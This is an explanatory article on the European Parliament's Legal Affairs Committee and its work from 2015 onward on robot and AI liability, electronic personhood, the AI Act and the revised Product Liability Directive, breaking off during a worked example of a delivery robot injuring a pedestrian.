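# The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee on robotics, AI liability and copyright

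## The committee's powers and the 2017 resolution on robots

The European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) handles civil and commercial law, company law and intellectual property. It also checks the legal basis of EU bills and examines requests to lift members' immunity. Parliament's rules of procedure also make it responsible for ethical questions about new technologies, which helps to explain why it wrote about robots. Its members elected Ilhan Kyuchyuk, a Bulgarian in the liberal Renew Europe group, as chair in July 2024 for a term of two and a half years.

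Since 2015 JURI has tried to settle who pays when a robot or an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, and on what terms developers may train AI on copyrighted works. It began with robots, and its report on them led the European Parliament to adopt a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a directive.

### Asking for a law

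Parliament had to ask because the EU treaties give the Commission, the Union's executive, the sole right to propose legislation in nearly every field. This is meant to ensure that proposals come from a body that serves the Union as a whole and is independent of any one country or party. Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then amend the proposal and either adopt it as binding law or reject it. When the Commission proposes a law in JURI's field, the committee drafts Parliament's amendments, and its rapporteur, the member in charge of the text, negotiates with the Council.

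The committee can write a report even when the Commission has proposed nothing. An own-initiative report (INI) leads to a resolution that states Parliament's view. The resolution needs only a majority of the votes cast and is not legally binding. With a legislative-initiative report (INL), such as the robotics report, Parliament uses Article 225 of the EU treaty (TFEU) to request a law and recommend what the law should contain. This takes a majority of all members, including those who are absent, which in 2017 meant 376 out of 751. The Commission may refuse the request but must give its reasons.

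The procedure for passing a resolution is much the same for both. The committee appoints a rapporteur, and the other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate for them. The rapporteur on the robotics file, Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), had five shadows, according to Parltrack, an independent database of parliamentary records. Six other committees sent opinions, and the database lists 926 amendments. After the committee has voted, its report goes to the plenary, the full Parliament, where members can amend it again or vote on single sentences. Only the text adopted there is Parliament's position. The robot tax proposal, for example, made headlines in January as part of the JURI report but had been dropped by the middle of February.

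Work on the report began in 2015, when JURI set up a working group to draw up European civil law rules for robotics. The group delivered its draft (Delvaux 2016, *règles de droit civil sur la robotique*) on 31 May 2016, according to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a European Parliament study for the committee. The committee approved the report on 12 January 2017, according to European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence*. Verdict reported a vote of 17 to 2, with 2 abstentions.

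### Why the members thought existing law would fail

Most of what follows depends on the difference between strict and fault-based liability. Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. Under fault-based liability, she must prove that someone breached a duty of care, for instance that the operator ignored a warning about the brakes, and that this caused the accident. Under strict liability, she only has to prove that the robot broke her wrist, and the operator must pay even if it took every precaution. The EU's Product Liability Directive (PLD) has also made producers liable without fault since 1985, but the victim must prove that the product was defective.

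In recitals Z to AI of the resolution (the reasons that precede its requests), the European Parliament argued that existing liability rules would not cover robots that can learn. It defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control, and treated it as a purely technological property that comes in degrees. The more autonomous a robot is, in Parliament's view, the less sense it makes to regard it as a tool of its maker, owner or user. Parliament said that existing law holds a person liable when the harmful act can be traced to them and they could have foreseen and avoided it. A robot that takes its own decisions may make both conditions impossible to meet, so that nobody can identify who should pay.

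Members did not think the PLD would close the liability gap. They read it as covering only manufacturing defects, and noted that the victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. This is harder when robots learn, because each draws on its own experience and behaves somewhat unpredictably, so a harmful act does not necessarily mean that the robot was defective when it left the factory. Members saw similar problems in contract law once machines choose their counterparties, negotiate terms and conclude deals.

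This reasoning is stronger against fault-based liability than against liability in general. In recital AD, members conceded that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. Where national law has such a rule, the pedestrian does not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the accident, and the robot's autonomy does not affect her claim. Parliament also described the PLD too narrowly. The 1985 directive defines a defect by the safety people are entitled to expect, so it covers dangerous designs as well as manufacturing errors. Proof is still difficult, and a gap remains wherever no strict rule applies.

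Some members described the problem about that strongly. In the plenary debate of 15 February 2017, recorded in the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017), Therese Comodini Cachia, speaking for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), said that the current framework "may not entirely work for robotics". Jan Philipp Albrecht, for the Greens, wanted a natural or legal person behind every decision of a robot, with no gaps in liability. He was surprised at how hesitant the Commission was.

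### Smart robots, insurance and the fund

Parliament left the legal definitions to the Commission but listed the features of a "smart robot":

- it acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment;
- it learns from experience and interaction (an optional criterion);
- it has at least a minor physical support;
- it adapts its behaviour to its environment;
- it is not alive in the biological sense.

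The physical requirement matters most because, on its natural reading, it excludes programs that screen loan applications or write text, however much harm they do. Yet in paragraph 51 members asked for an instrument covering "robotics and AI". The list in the annex differs slightly, as it makes learning a requirement rather than an option and omits the point about biological life.

The resolution proposed an EU-wide register of advanced robots to make them traceable. The register would cover only categories where the Commission found this necessary, and a new European robotics agency might run it. Registration would also have made the insurance proposals workable, because victims need the robot to be identified before they can claim.

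Parliament left the choice of liability rule open and asked the Commission to evaluate in depth whether strict liability or a "risk management approach" should apply. Paragraph 55 describes the risk management approach as focusing on the person able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects, rather than the person who acted negligently. For the delivery robot, that might be the operator, who decides on routes and speeds, or the manufacturer, who can correct the software in every machine at once. The members gave no test for choosing between the two. Delvaux told the plenary that either strict liability or risk management would be acceptable as long as victims received compensation. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who had written the industry committee's opinion, objected that strict liability shifts all the responsibility onto manufacturers and leaves users passive.

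Under paragraph 56, once it is clear who bears ultimate responsibility, liability should be proportional to the instructions the robot received and to its degree of autonomy, so that longer training means more responsibility for the trainer. But members warned against confusing the skills a robot gets from training with those it develops by learning on its own. They did not explain how a court would separate the two, and it is hard to see how one could when a machine keeps learning in use. They added that, for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

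In its 2017 resolution, Parliament insisted that, except in cases of property damage, no future law should reduce what a victim can recover merely because a non-human agent caused the harm.

Whichever liability rule the Commission chose, someone would need the money to pay compensation. The members drew on motor insurance for a scheme in which producers or owners of certain robots would have to insure them, and a fund would pay where no cover existed. They noted that motor insurance covers the acts and failures of drivers, whereas insurance for robots would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. Parliament described compulsory insurance as "a possible solution" in paragraph 57 and as an option for the Commission to explore in paragraph 59, but was firmer in the annex, where it wrote that such a scheme "should be established".

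The options in paragraph 59 would work together roughly as follows. The pedestrian would look up the robot's registration number in the EU register to find which fund covers the robot, who has paid into it and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage. The owner's or producer's insurer would pay, or the fund if neither had insurance. Parliament left open whether there should be one general fund or one for each category of robot, and whether contributors should pay once, when a robot goes on the market, or throughout its life. In return for contributing, or for jointly taking out insurance, a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user might have limited liability. Under the rule on damages, this limit could apply only to property damage, so it would not affect her claim for the wrist. The last option was electronic personhood, a legal status that would make the robot itself responsible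 for compensating for the damage.

In the resolution, members also asked for advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records every transaction and the logic behind the machine's decisions. They wanted investigators to have access to source code, input data and construction details after an accident. These measures might help someone who has to prove why a robot acted as it did more than the choice between liability rules would.

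Angel Dzhambazki, the shadow rapporteur for the conservative ECR group, opposed the insurance scheme. He told the European Parliament that consumers would end up bearing its cost and that neither insurers nor the robotics industry would support such an early move. According to EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017), the insurers' federation, Insurance Europe, welcomed parts of Parliament's work on the day of the vote but had reservations. Carlos Moedas, speaking for the Commission, did not promise legislation but said that the Commission was already evaluating the PLD and consulting on liability for autonomous systems.

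### The Charter on Robotics

The resolution's annex contains a Charter on Robotics, which Parliament drew up with the help of its Scientific Foresight Unit (STOA). The charter consists of a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees (the panels that review research involving people) and two model licences, one for designers and one for users. None of it is binding. The engineers' code is voluntary by its own terms. The licences have no issuing authority and carry no penalties, and each is a list of things that "you" should do or may not do.

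The code for engineers consists mostly of general principles. Robots should act in people's best interests and do no harm; people should be free to decide how they interact with robots; and the benefits of robotics should be fairly distributed, and care robots in particular should be affordable. It also includes the principles of precaution, inclusiveness and accountability to future generations. An engineer could accept these principles without knowing what to change in a design. A few duties are more specific. Engineers should promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public, obtain informed consent before a person interacts with a machine, and destroy personal data on request. Funding bodies should ask for a risk assessment with every research proposal.

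The code for ethics committees is the easiest to check because it is largely about procedure. A committee should include both men and women and at least one specialist in ethics. It should monitor approved research until it ends and consider withdrawing approval if the work turns out to be unethical.

The designers' licence mixes the two kinds of provision. A designer "should take into account" dignity, freedom and justice, which an inspector could not verify. The designer should also build in a kill switch, make the robot's decision steps traceable, make sure people can recognise it as a robot, and get a favourable opinion from an ethics committee before testing it in a real environment. Users should respect human frailty. More concretely, they may not turn a robot into a weapon or collect personal information without the explicit consent of the person concerned.

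### The robot tax, basic income and the vote

The committee's version, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), contained two passages on work that are missing from the adopted text. In recital K, the committee warned that robots might take over much of the work people do without new jobs replacing the old ones. It wanted to see a tax on the work a robot performs, or a fee for using and maintaining one, examined as a way to support and retrain the unemployed. In paragraph 44, it called for a debate on new employment models, including the possible introduction of a general basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It did not propose adopting any of these measures.

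Opponents still attacked the robot tax and basic income in the plenary. Kallas said that a robot tax would kill innovation and drive engineers abroad. Michał Boni, a Polish EPP member, thought it was the wrong time for new taxes and preferred programmes to help workers adjust. Pavel Svoboda, also of the EPP, thought basic income was too far from any foreseeable reality, and Axel Voss, a German colleague who later led much of the committee's liability work, saw no need for the report to cover it. Delvaux had already said that nobody could predict whether robots would destroy more jobs than they created, and that she did not want opponents to kill the debate before it had begun. Heidi Hautala of the Greens and Dario Tamburrano of the Eurosceptic EFDD group backed her on basic income. According to Insurance Journal (2017), the robot industry argued that automation raises productivity and so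 creates jobs, and that countries with many robots, such as Germany with its car industry, also have high employment. That correlation is equally consistent with successful industries being able to afford robots.

The European Parliament's minutes of 16 February, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), show how the plenary removed the passage on basic income. The liberal ALDE group and the EPP requested a split vote on paragraph 44, which let members keep the sentence about the future of social security while striking the one about basic income. Members also rejected Recital K, which included the robot tax, in a separate roll-call vote. The cut most relevant to liability was paragraph 59(g), in which the committee had suggested a way for consumers to claim compensation collectively from the makers of malfunctioning machines.

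Delvaux blamed ALDE, the EPP and the ECR, and said she was disappointed that they had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market", according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). In a tweet quoted in Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*, she complained that a coalition of the right would not have an open debate. She had a point about the debate, but the majority had not ignored jobs altogether. In the adopted text, Parliament still asks the Commission to monitor where robots create and destroy work and to study the effects on social security, but no longer mentions a way to pay for them.

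The amended resolution passed comfortably, although Parliament has published two different counts. Its press service announced 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, that afternoon (European Parliament, 2017), and newspapers reported those figures. The summary on Parliament's Legislative Observatory, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, as does Parltrack. The newspapers probably copied the press release and Parltrack the summary, so neither confirms the count it repeats. Unless someone recounts the roll call in the minutes, the same-day figure is safer to cite. Both counts exceed the 376 votes in favour that Article 225 required.

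## Electronic personhood, the Commission's reply and the AI Act, 2017 to 2024

In paragraph 59(f) of the 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to explore "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be electronic persons. Parliament added that the status might "possibly" apply wherever a robot makes autonomous decisions or otherwise deals with third parties independently. This is consistent with paragraph 56, where Parliament placed responsibility on a human "at least at the present stage". But 59(f) is loosely worded, and could cover even a fairly simple delivery robot because it deals with strangers without anyone steering it.

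Personhood was one of six options in paragraph 59, but it got most of the publicity. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017), a commentator called this a great shame because the report had many other merits.

### The case for the status

Supporters compared the robot to a company, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued. A company's creditors can normally claim its assets but not its shareholders' assets. In *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, Delcker (2018) traced the idea to the 13th century, when Pope Innocent IV gave monasteries a similar status. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that holding the manufacturer or owner liable would no longer work once machines were fully autonomous.

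Electronic personhood would let the pedestrian whose wrist the delivery robot broke sue only the robot, without having to find out whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the owner was to blame. The robot's own fund or insurance would pay her. A person or company would have to put money into the fund beforehand. Some supporters thought the robot could pay in from the wealth it earned, but a robot that injures someone in its first week has earned nothing.

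Electronic personhood may be unnecessary. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, pointed out that a defendant can pay damages only if it can own property. If a central fund paid instead, the arrangement would be closer to compulsory insurance, and legal personality would be a formality. Parliament had already listed both a fund and insurance as separate options. Personhood would add a named defendant and, depending on the details, a barrier between the victim and the people responsible for the robot.

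### Nevejans's study for the committee

JURI had heard the main objections before it voted. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the Université d'Artois in France, completed her study for the European Parliament in October 2016. She was commenting on the May 2016 draft, which gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations" and did not yet include the words "in the long run".

Nevejans argued that a company can act in law only because human beings act for it. If a human also acts for the robot, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction with no purpose. If nobody does, the robot itself must be the legal actor, and she thought a machine without consciousness or a will of its own could not be one. Her first conclusion does not follow, because people act for every company too, and companies are still useful because their assets are separate from those people's. Whether separate funds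 for robots would also be useful depends on who pays into them and how much.

Her better objection was the practical one that an insurance scheme, perhaps with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively and would not require a new kind of legal person. She was open to strict liability but wanted a human to bear it.

Nevejans also feared that rights would follow from the status. She wrote that nobody would have a reason to buy a farm robot that could demand leave, or a care robot that could demand a salary before it looked after an elderly person. This was a fair concern about the May draft, but Parliament removed the reference to rights before the final vote. Legislatures can also decide which rights a legal person has, and companies have fewer than people do. Finally, she thought the status would blur the line between humans and machines and call Europe's humanist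 foundations into question.

### The open letter of 2018

In early 2018 the Commission was preparing its first AI strategy. Nevejans, in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, warned that the strategy might include legal personality for robots and asked experts to sign a letter against the idea. Delcker counted 156 signatories from 14 countries by mid-April. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), whose author had signed after attending a seminar on the subject in Utrecht, reported 257 by 8 June.

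The signatories first rejected the premise that nobody would be able to prove liability for a self-learning robot. In the English text that Gizmodo printed, they attributed it to an "overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", science fiction and sensational press announcements. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had not signed, told Gizmodo that cats also make autonomous decisions, but nobody holds them legally responsible. Parliament had overstated the problem, but this does not show that existing civil law was sufficient, as the signatories also believed. An injured pedestrian may have a good claim against the manufacturer and still lose because she cannot prove a defect in software she has never seen. Delvaux told Delcker she was "more and more convinced" that current law could not deal with self-learning machines.

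The signatories then rejected three legal models for the status. Under the natural person model, a robot would have rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which they said would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. The headline of Cuddy (2018), *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, came from this argument, although Parliament had not asked for human rights for robots. The sociologist James Hughes called the argument circular, because its premise is that only humans can hold such rights.

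In *Apples, oranges, robots*, Pagallo (2018) thought both sides were confusing two kinds of status. A legal person has rights and duties of its own, while an accountable agent can create rights and obligations, for itself or others, without being a legal person. Slaves in ancient Rome did business this way, and the EU operated for almost two decades without legal personality. Pagallo found it unclear which status Parliament meant by "electronic persons".

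The signatories argued against the company model by repeating Nevejans's point that a legal entity has humans to represent and direct it, and a robot does not. The law is less strict: Chesterman lists temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador among the entities with legal personality. People have to speak for the river in court, but an owner could do the same for a robot.

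The danger for victims is a better reason to reject the comparison with companies. Nevejans told Delcker that personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers", and another signatory, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, called the proposal a "slimy way" for them to escape it. Chesterman agrees that businesses would have an incentive to transfer risk to electronic persons. The law lets companies transfer risk in this way because limited liability encourages investment, and courts can sometimes hold the people behind a company liable if they abuse it. A robot could also run out of money. Pagallo acknowledges both risks but considers it an empirical question whether the law could control them. He points to the special zones where Japan has tested robots and the rules for them. In 59(f), Parliament did not say how much money an electronic person must have or who pays when the money runs out.

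The last model was the trust, in which a trustee manages assets for someone else's benefit. According to UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the signatories objected that trusts are complex, would not settle liability and still need a human trustee. Pagallo replied that their list of models was incomplete. Scholars had also suggested registries, insurance and a modern form of the Roman *peculium*, a sum that the head of a household gave a slave to trade with. None of these requires personhood, so his correction adds little to the case for 59(f).

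The EU can harmonise national laws where this is necessary for the single market. At the Utrecht seminar, the EU lawyer Sybe de Vries doubted that this power would cover a new civil law regime for robots, an objection that was not in the letter.

Delvaux answered the letter on 13 April 2018. Hansens reports in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that she said the experts had read only part of her report, which asked the Commission to study electronic personhood, not to create it. She was right about what the text asked for. She preferred the risk management approach, and had also told Delcker that Parliament might eventually conclude that electronic personhood was "not a good idea".

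### The public consultation

Parliament opened a public consultation in February 2017, shortly before the plenary vote. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017), the aim was to start a broad debate and gather material for a report on the cost of having no EU rules. The general public was asked 15 questions, and specialists were asked 17, plus 47 optional questions on particular fields.

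Evas (2017), in *Public consultation on robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, presented the first results that July. Only 259 individuals and 39 organisations had completed the survey. Most had a positive view of robots and AI, and 90% thought regulation was necessary. Of that 90%, 96% wanted the EU or an international body to regulate, or about 86% of all respondents. *Europeans Express Positive Views on AI and Robotics*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, reports strong support for a central EU regulator. But according to Evas's slides, the survey asked whether to regulate jointly or leave it to member states, so support for common rules does not necessarily show support for a new body to enforce them.

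These percentages describe the people who chose to reply and are a poor guide to the views of Europeans in general. Of the individuals, 72% were men, 65% had at least a master's degree and only 3% were over 65, although care robots for the elderly were one of the subjects. In *Response to the European Parliament's Public Consultation on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, New (2017) also complained on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that the questions seemed designed to elicit support for a policy based on fear. Evas reported no result on electronic personhood.

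### The Commission's reply and the experts of 2019

In the February 2017 debate, Commissioner Carlos Moedas pointed out that EU laws on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots, according to The Parliament Magazine. The Commission replied formally on 16 May, three months after the vote. It announced work on product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding, the National Law Review reported. It therefore accepted that liability needed attention, but put off deciding whether it required a new law. It did not propose the robotics directive Parliament had requested.

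The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018. Pagallo noted that the announcement did not mention electronic personhood. In it, the Commission promised ethical guidelines and, by mid-2019, guidance on interpreting the Product Liability Directive in light of new technology. An expert group appointed by the Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Like Parliament's Charter on Robotics, the guidelines were voluntary, but they covered AI in general and included a checklist for developers.

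On liability, the Commission turned to a separate expert group, which published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* in November 2019. The experts recommended strict liability for whoever operates a technology that exposes the public to an increased risk of significant harm, such as a robot in a public space. A company that controls the system more than its owner does, for example by running the software, could count as the operator. Producers would remain liable for defects caused after sale by updates under their control. If a system should have recorded its own operation and did not, the court could presume the fact that the missing record would have helped to prove. This would attach a legal consequence to the absence of the "black box" from the 2017 resolution. The experts also recommended compulsory insurance for the more dangerous technologies.

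The group also rejected electronic personhood, mostly on practical grounds. It argued that existing persons or bodies could and should answer for the harm. An electronic person would need assets, and limiting claims to those assets would in effect cap liability. Victims would then try to claim against the people behind the robot, as creditors sometimes do with companies. This reasoning is more persuasive than most of the open letter because it does not depend on what robots are or may become.

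Parliament had dropped the idea of electronic personhood by 20 October 2020, when it adopted three JURI reports on AI. In the resolution on liability, it said that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. In the resolution on intellectual property, it said that giving AI legal personality would be inappropriate and would weaken the incentives for human creators.

### Two reports on ethics

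The third report that day was a legislative initiative by Iban García del Blanco, a Spanish member of the Socialists and Democrats. Parliament adopted it by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. García del Blanco attached a complete draft regulation on the ethics of AI, robotics and related technologies, with binding duties for those who develop, deploy or use them.

Most of the duties applied only to high-risk technologies. The annex listed sectors, such as employment, health care, transport and defence, and uses, such as recruitment, grading students, granting loans and automated driving. A technology had to match both a listed sector and a listed use. Software that ranks job applicants would qualify, but a talking toy would not, regardless of what it said to children. The Commission had proposed much the same test in its White Paper on AI in February 2020. Such lists make the law predictable,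 but they don't cover an unforeseen harmful use until someone amends them.

High-risk systems would have to be safe, transparent and free of discriminatory bias. They would remain under full human oversight, and people would have to be able to alter or halt them. A national supervisory authority would assess each system and, if it complied, issue a European certificate of ethical compliance. Only public authorities could use remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public places, and only for a substantial public interest. Anyone harmed by a breach would have a right to redress.

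Some of the draft would have been difficult to enforce. An inspector can check whether a machine has a stop button, but García del Blanco also wanted machines to promote gender equality and contribute to social well-being, and it is less clear how to certify that.

Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the nationalist Identity and Democracy group, wrote an own-initiative report on the civil and military uses of AI under international law. It passed on 20 January 2021 by a much narrower margin, 364 to 274 with 52 abstentions. Parliament said that a human must be able to control military AI and answer for its use. It considered autonomous weapons lawful only under such control and called for a ban on the rest. It wanted people to know when civilian authorities use AI in decisions about them, and to be able to appeal those decisions. It also called for a ban on intrusive social scoring, in which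 an authority rates people by their behaviour.

### JURI's part in the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. JURI had some claim to lead the negotiations because García del Blanco had written Parliament's draft regulation. But the Commission had written the bill largely as a product-safety law for the single market, which the internal market committee (IMCO) handles. The bill also restricted police use of biometric identification, a subject for the civil liberties committee (LIBE). The political group leaders settled the dispute in December 2021 by putting IMCO and LIBE jointly in charge.

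JURI became an associated committee, with the final say at committee stage on provisions about transparency, human oversight and codes of conduct. The lead committees had to accept its amendments on matters within its exclusive competence without a vote. This gave JURI more power than an ordinary opinion, which lead committees may ignore, but no co-rapporteur in the talks with the Council.

Axel Voss, who had written the 2020 liability report, drafted the opinion, and the committee adopted it in September 2022. The opinion's main addition was a set of principles for all AI systems, whatever their risk: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. Parliament included such principles in its negotiating position of June 2023 but specified that they created no new obligations. In the final act they appear only in a recital and as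 a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

The Commission also did not create the agency that Parliament had requested in 2017. Parliament wanted it to have its own budget and a staff of regulators and outside technical and ethical experts, who would advise public authorities, monitor robots in every sector and recommend rules. In June 2023 Parliament asked for an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, but in January 2024 the Commission set up the office within one of its own departments. The office is less independent than the agency would have been but has more power. It supervises general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models. It can demand documents and test the models, and the Commission can fine their providers. National authorities supervise most other systems, including most robots.

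Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Act contains many of the measures JURI had asked for, but the Commission's guidelines and White Paper had also favoured similar measures, so it is hard to say how many are due to the committee.

| What JURI's reports requested | What the AI Act contains |
|---|---|
| A register of advanced robots, linked to a compensation fund (2017) | A database of high-risk AI systems, with no entry for each machine and no fund |
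| High risk only if both sector and use are listed (2020) | A list of uses, plus AI in certain regulated products; some listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems (2020) | Required |
| A certificate of ethical compliance from a national authority (2020) | No ethics certificate; providers assess many high-risk systems themselves |
| Biometric identification in public places only by public authorities (2020) | A ban on real-time use by the police, with exceptions |
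| A ban on intrusive social scoring by authorities (2021) | A ban covering public and private bodies |
| Human control of military AI (2020 and 2021) | Nothing; systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt |

The AI Act includes only part of the right to redress in García del Blanco's draft. People can complain to a national authority and, after certain decisions based on high-risk AI, demand an explanation, but the act does not entitle them to compensation.

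## Liability for harm caused by AI, 2020 to 2026

The European Parliament adopted Axel Voss's report on AI liability on 20 October 2020, by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. Of the AI reports adopted that day, it followed most directly from the 2017 robotics resolution. Members had left the choice of liability rule to the Commission in 2017, but this time they chose one and included a complete draft regulation in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020).

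### Voss's draft regulation

The draft covered the liability of operators. Producers would stay under the Product Liability Directive, which Parliament wanted the Commission to update, and members thought national fault law was usually adequate for harm caused by hackers. They reasoned that the operator of an AI system controls a risk, as a car owner does, and is often the first person a victim can find.

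A frontend operator, such as a courier company that sends out delivery robots, benefits from using the system and has some control over its risk. A backend operator, such as a firm that runs the robots' navigation software from its own servers, continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support. An injured pedestrian could claim the whole sum from either operator, and the two would then divide it according to how much control each had. If the backend operator was also the producer, the pedestrian would have to claim against it under the Product Liability Directive (PLD).

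Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable. They could not avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously, only by showing force majeure, an extraordinary event outside their control. Parliament defined a system as high-risk if its autonomous operation had a significant potential to cause harm in a way that was random and went beyond what people could reasonably expect. An annex was to list all such systems, and the Commission would review it at least every six months. But Parliament left the annex blank, so it was unclear whether the strict rule covered delivery robots, for example. Members also wanted strict liability for unlisted systems that repeatedly caused serious harm, but they put this in paragraph 21 of the resolution, not in the draft regulation.

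For all other systems, Voss kept fault-based liability but reversed the burden of proof. The operator would have to pay unless it could show either that the system had started without its knowledge despite all reasonable precautions, or that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. If a hacker had caused the harm and was untraceable or had no money, the operator would still have to pay.

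National law would set the amounts and time limits for fault-based claims. For strict liability, the draft had its own:

| Harm | Maximum compensation | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | €2 million | 30 years from the harm |
| Damage to property, or significant immaterial harm with a verifiable economic loss | €1 million | 10 years from the damage or 30 years from the operation that caused it, whichever ends first |

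Each maximum applied to one operation of one system, however many people it harmed. If a driverless van injured five people who each lost €1 million, they would share €2 million, or €400,000 each. Parliament explained that the PLD needs a higher ceiling because one defect can affect a whole product line. This does not explain why a badly injured person should bear the rest of the loss. The limit is also hard to reconcile with the 2017 resolution, in which members opposed reducing compensation just because a machine had caused the harm. A wrong cross-reference in Article 6 tied compensation for injuries to the €1 million ceiling for property.

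Operators of high-risk systems would have to insure themselves up to these amounts. Members knew that insurers had little data on AI accidents and might charge prohibitive premiums, but they rejected an EU fund paid for with public money. They only encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional cases, such as a disaster whose cost far exceeded the ceilings.

### The studies behind the draft

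Maéva EB. reports in *EPRS's New Study on Civil Liability Regime for AI* that the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) estimated common liability rules might be worth €54.8 billion by 2030 from more research and development, or about €498.3 billion with wider effects. According to the description of the method reproduced in Civile.it's *Dossier sulle responsabilità da Intelligenza artificiale* (2020), the researchers first estimated the net benefit of extra investment in AI research, then added the effects of fewer accidents, better health, a cleaner environment, tax revenue and gains to users.

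Almost nine-tenths of the larger figure therefore comes from the wider effects. The researchers called their figures preliminary and built on two earlier studies that they described as very partial, since these covered only certain sectors, such as autonomous vehicles, and mainly the effects on research. They compared EU rules with separate action by member states, so the estimate does not show that Voss's draft was better than some other EU law. Their survey of the law in 19 member states is more useful, as it found great differences in the existing rules and in how easily courts could adapt them to AI.

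JURI also commissioned a study from Andrea Bertolini, a private-law scholar in Pisa, who doubted that a single law could cover AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Bertolini (2020) proposed separate rules for fields such as drones, driverless cars and medical diagnosis. In each, he would combine strict liability with the risk management approach of 2017, so that the party best placed to handle the risk would pay the victim and could then recover the money from others in the supply chain.

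Bertolini objected that the word "deployer" in JURI's first draft was too broad. He gave the example of a partly automated car that hits a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. The driver, the owner, the producer, the internet provider, the company running the smart road and a car-sharing service might all be responsible. If the law uses one broad term for all of them, the pedestrian must either guess whom to sue or pay to sue everyone, and each of them may have to insure against the same accident. Parliament changed the word to "operator" and let victims recover full compensation from any one operator, which partly meets the objection. The pedestrian would still have to work out who counted as an operator, and both frontend and backend operators would still need insurance.

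Bertolini also opposed one ceiling for all technologies, because a light drone and a driverless car pose different risks. He warned that ceilings might be unconstitutional if they left victims without effective redress.

### What the Commission proposed instead

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives, the AILD and a revision of the PLD. The AILD contained no strict liability, compulsory insurance or ceilings. National fault law would still decide who had to pay, and the directive would only make fault-based claims easier to prove. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes its two main tools, court orders to disclose evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causality. They would have worked together as follows:

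1. The victim asks the provider or user of a high-risk system for evidence. If they refuse, a court can order them to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, provided that she has shown her claim to be plausible.
2. If the defendant disobeys the order, the court presumes that it breached its duty of care. Otherwise she must prove the breach herself.
3. She shows that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage, and that the breach is reasonably likely to have influenced that output.
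4. The court then presumes that the breach did cause the output, and the defendant can try to disprove it.

For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove. The greatest difference from Voss's draft is in the burden of proving fault. He would have made operators of ordinary systems prove that they were not at fault, while the AILD would normally have required the victim to prove fault.

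The revised Product Liability Directive (PLD) became law in 2024. The Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) and the Internal Market Committee (IMCO) jointly led Parliament's work on it, with Pascal Arimont, a Belgian EPP member, as JURI's rapporteur. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn after sale when deciding whether it is defective. Producers are also liable for defects in updates under their control.

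The victim still bears the burden of proof, but a court can order the producer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Compensation has no upper limit.

Member states must transpose the directive by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive continues to apply to older products, including robots already in use.

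### One broken wrist under four sets of rules

Suppose a delivery robot misjudges a wet pavement, brakes too late and breaks a pedestrian's wrist. The courier company has failed to install two software updates.

Under ordinary national fault law, the injured woman must prove that the company should have installed the updates and that the robot would then have stopped in time, but the company and the manufacturer hold the evidence. Some countries have strict liability for vehicles or for things in a person's keeping, so her chances of success depend on the country where the robot hit her.

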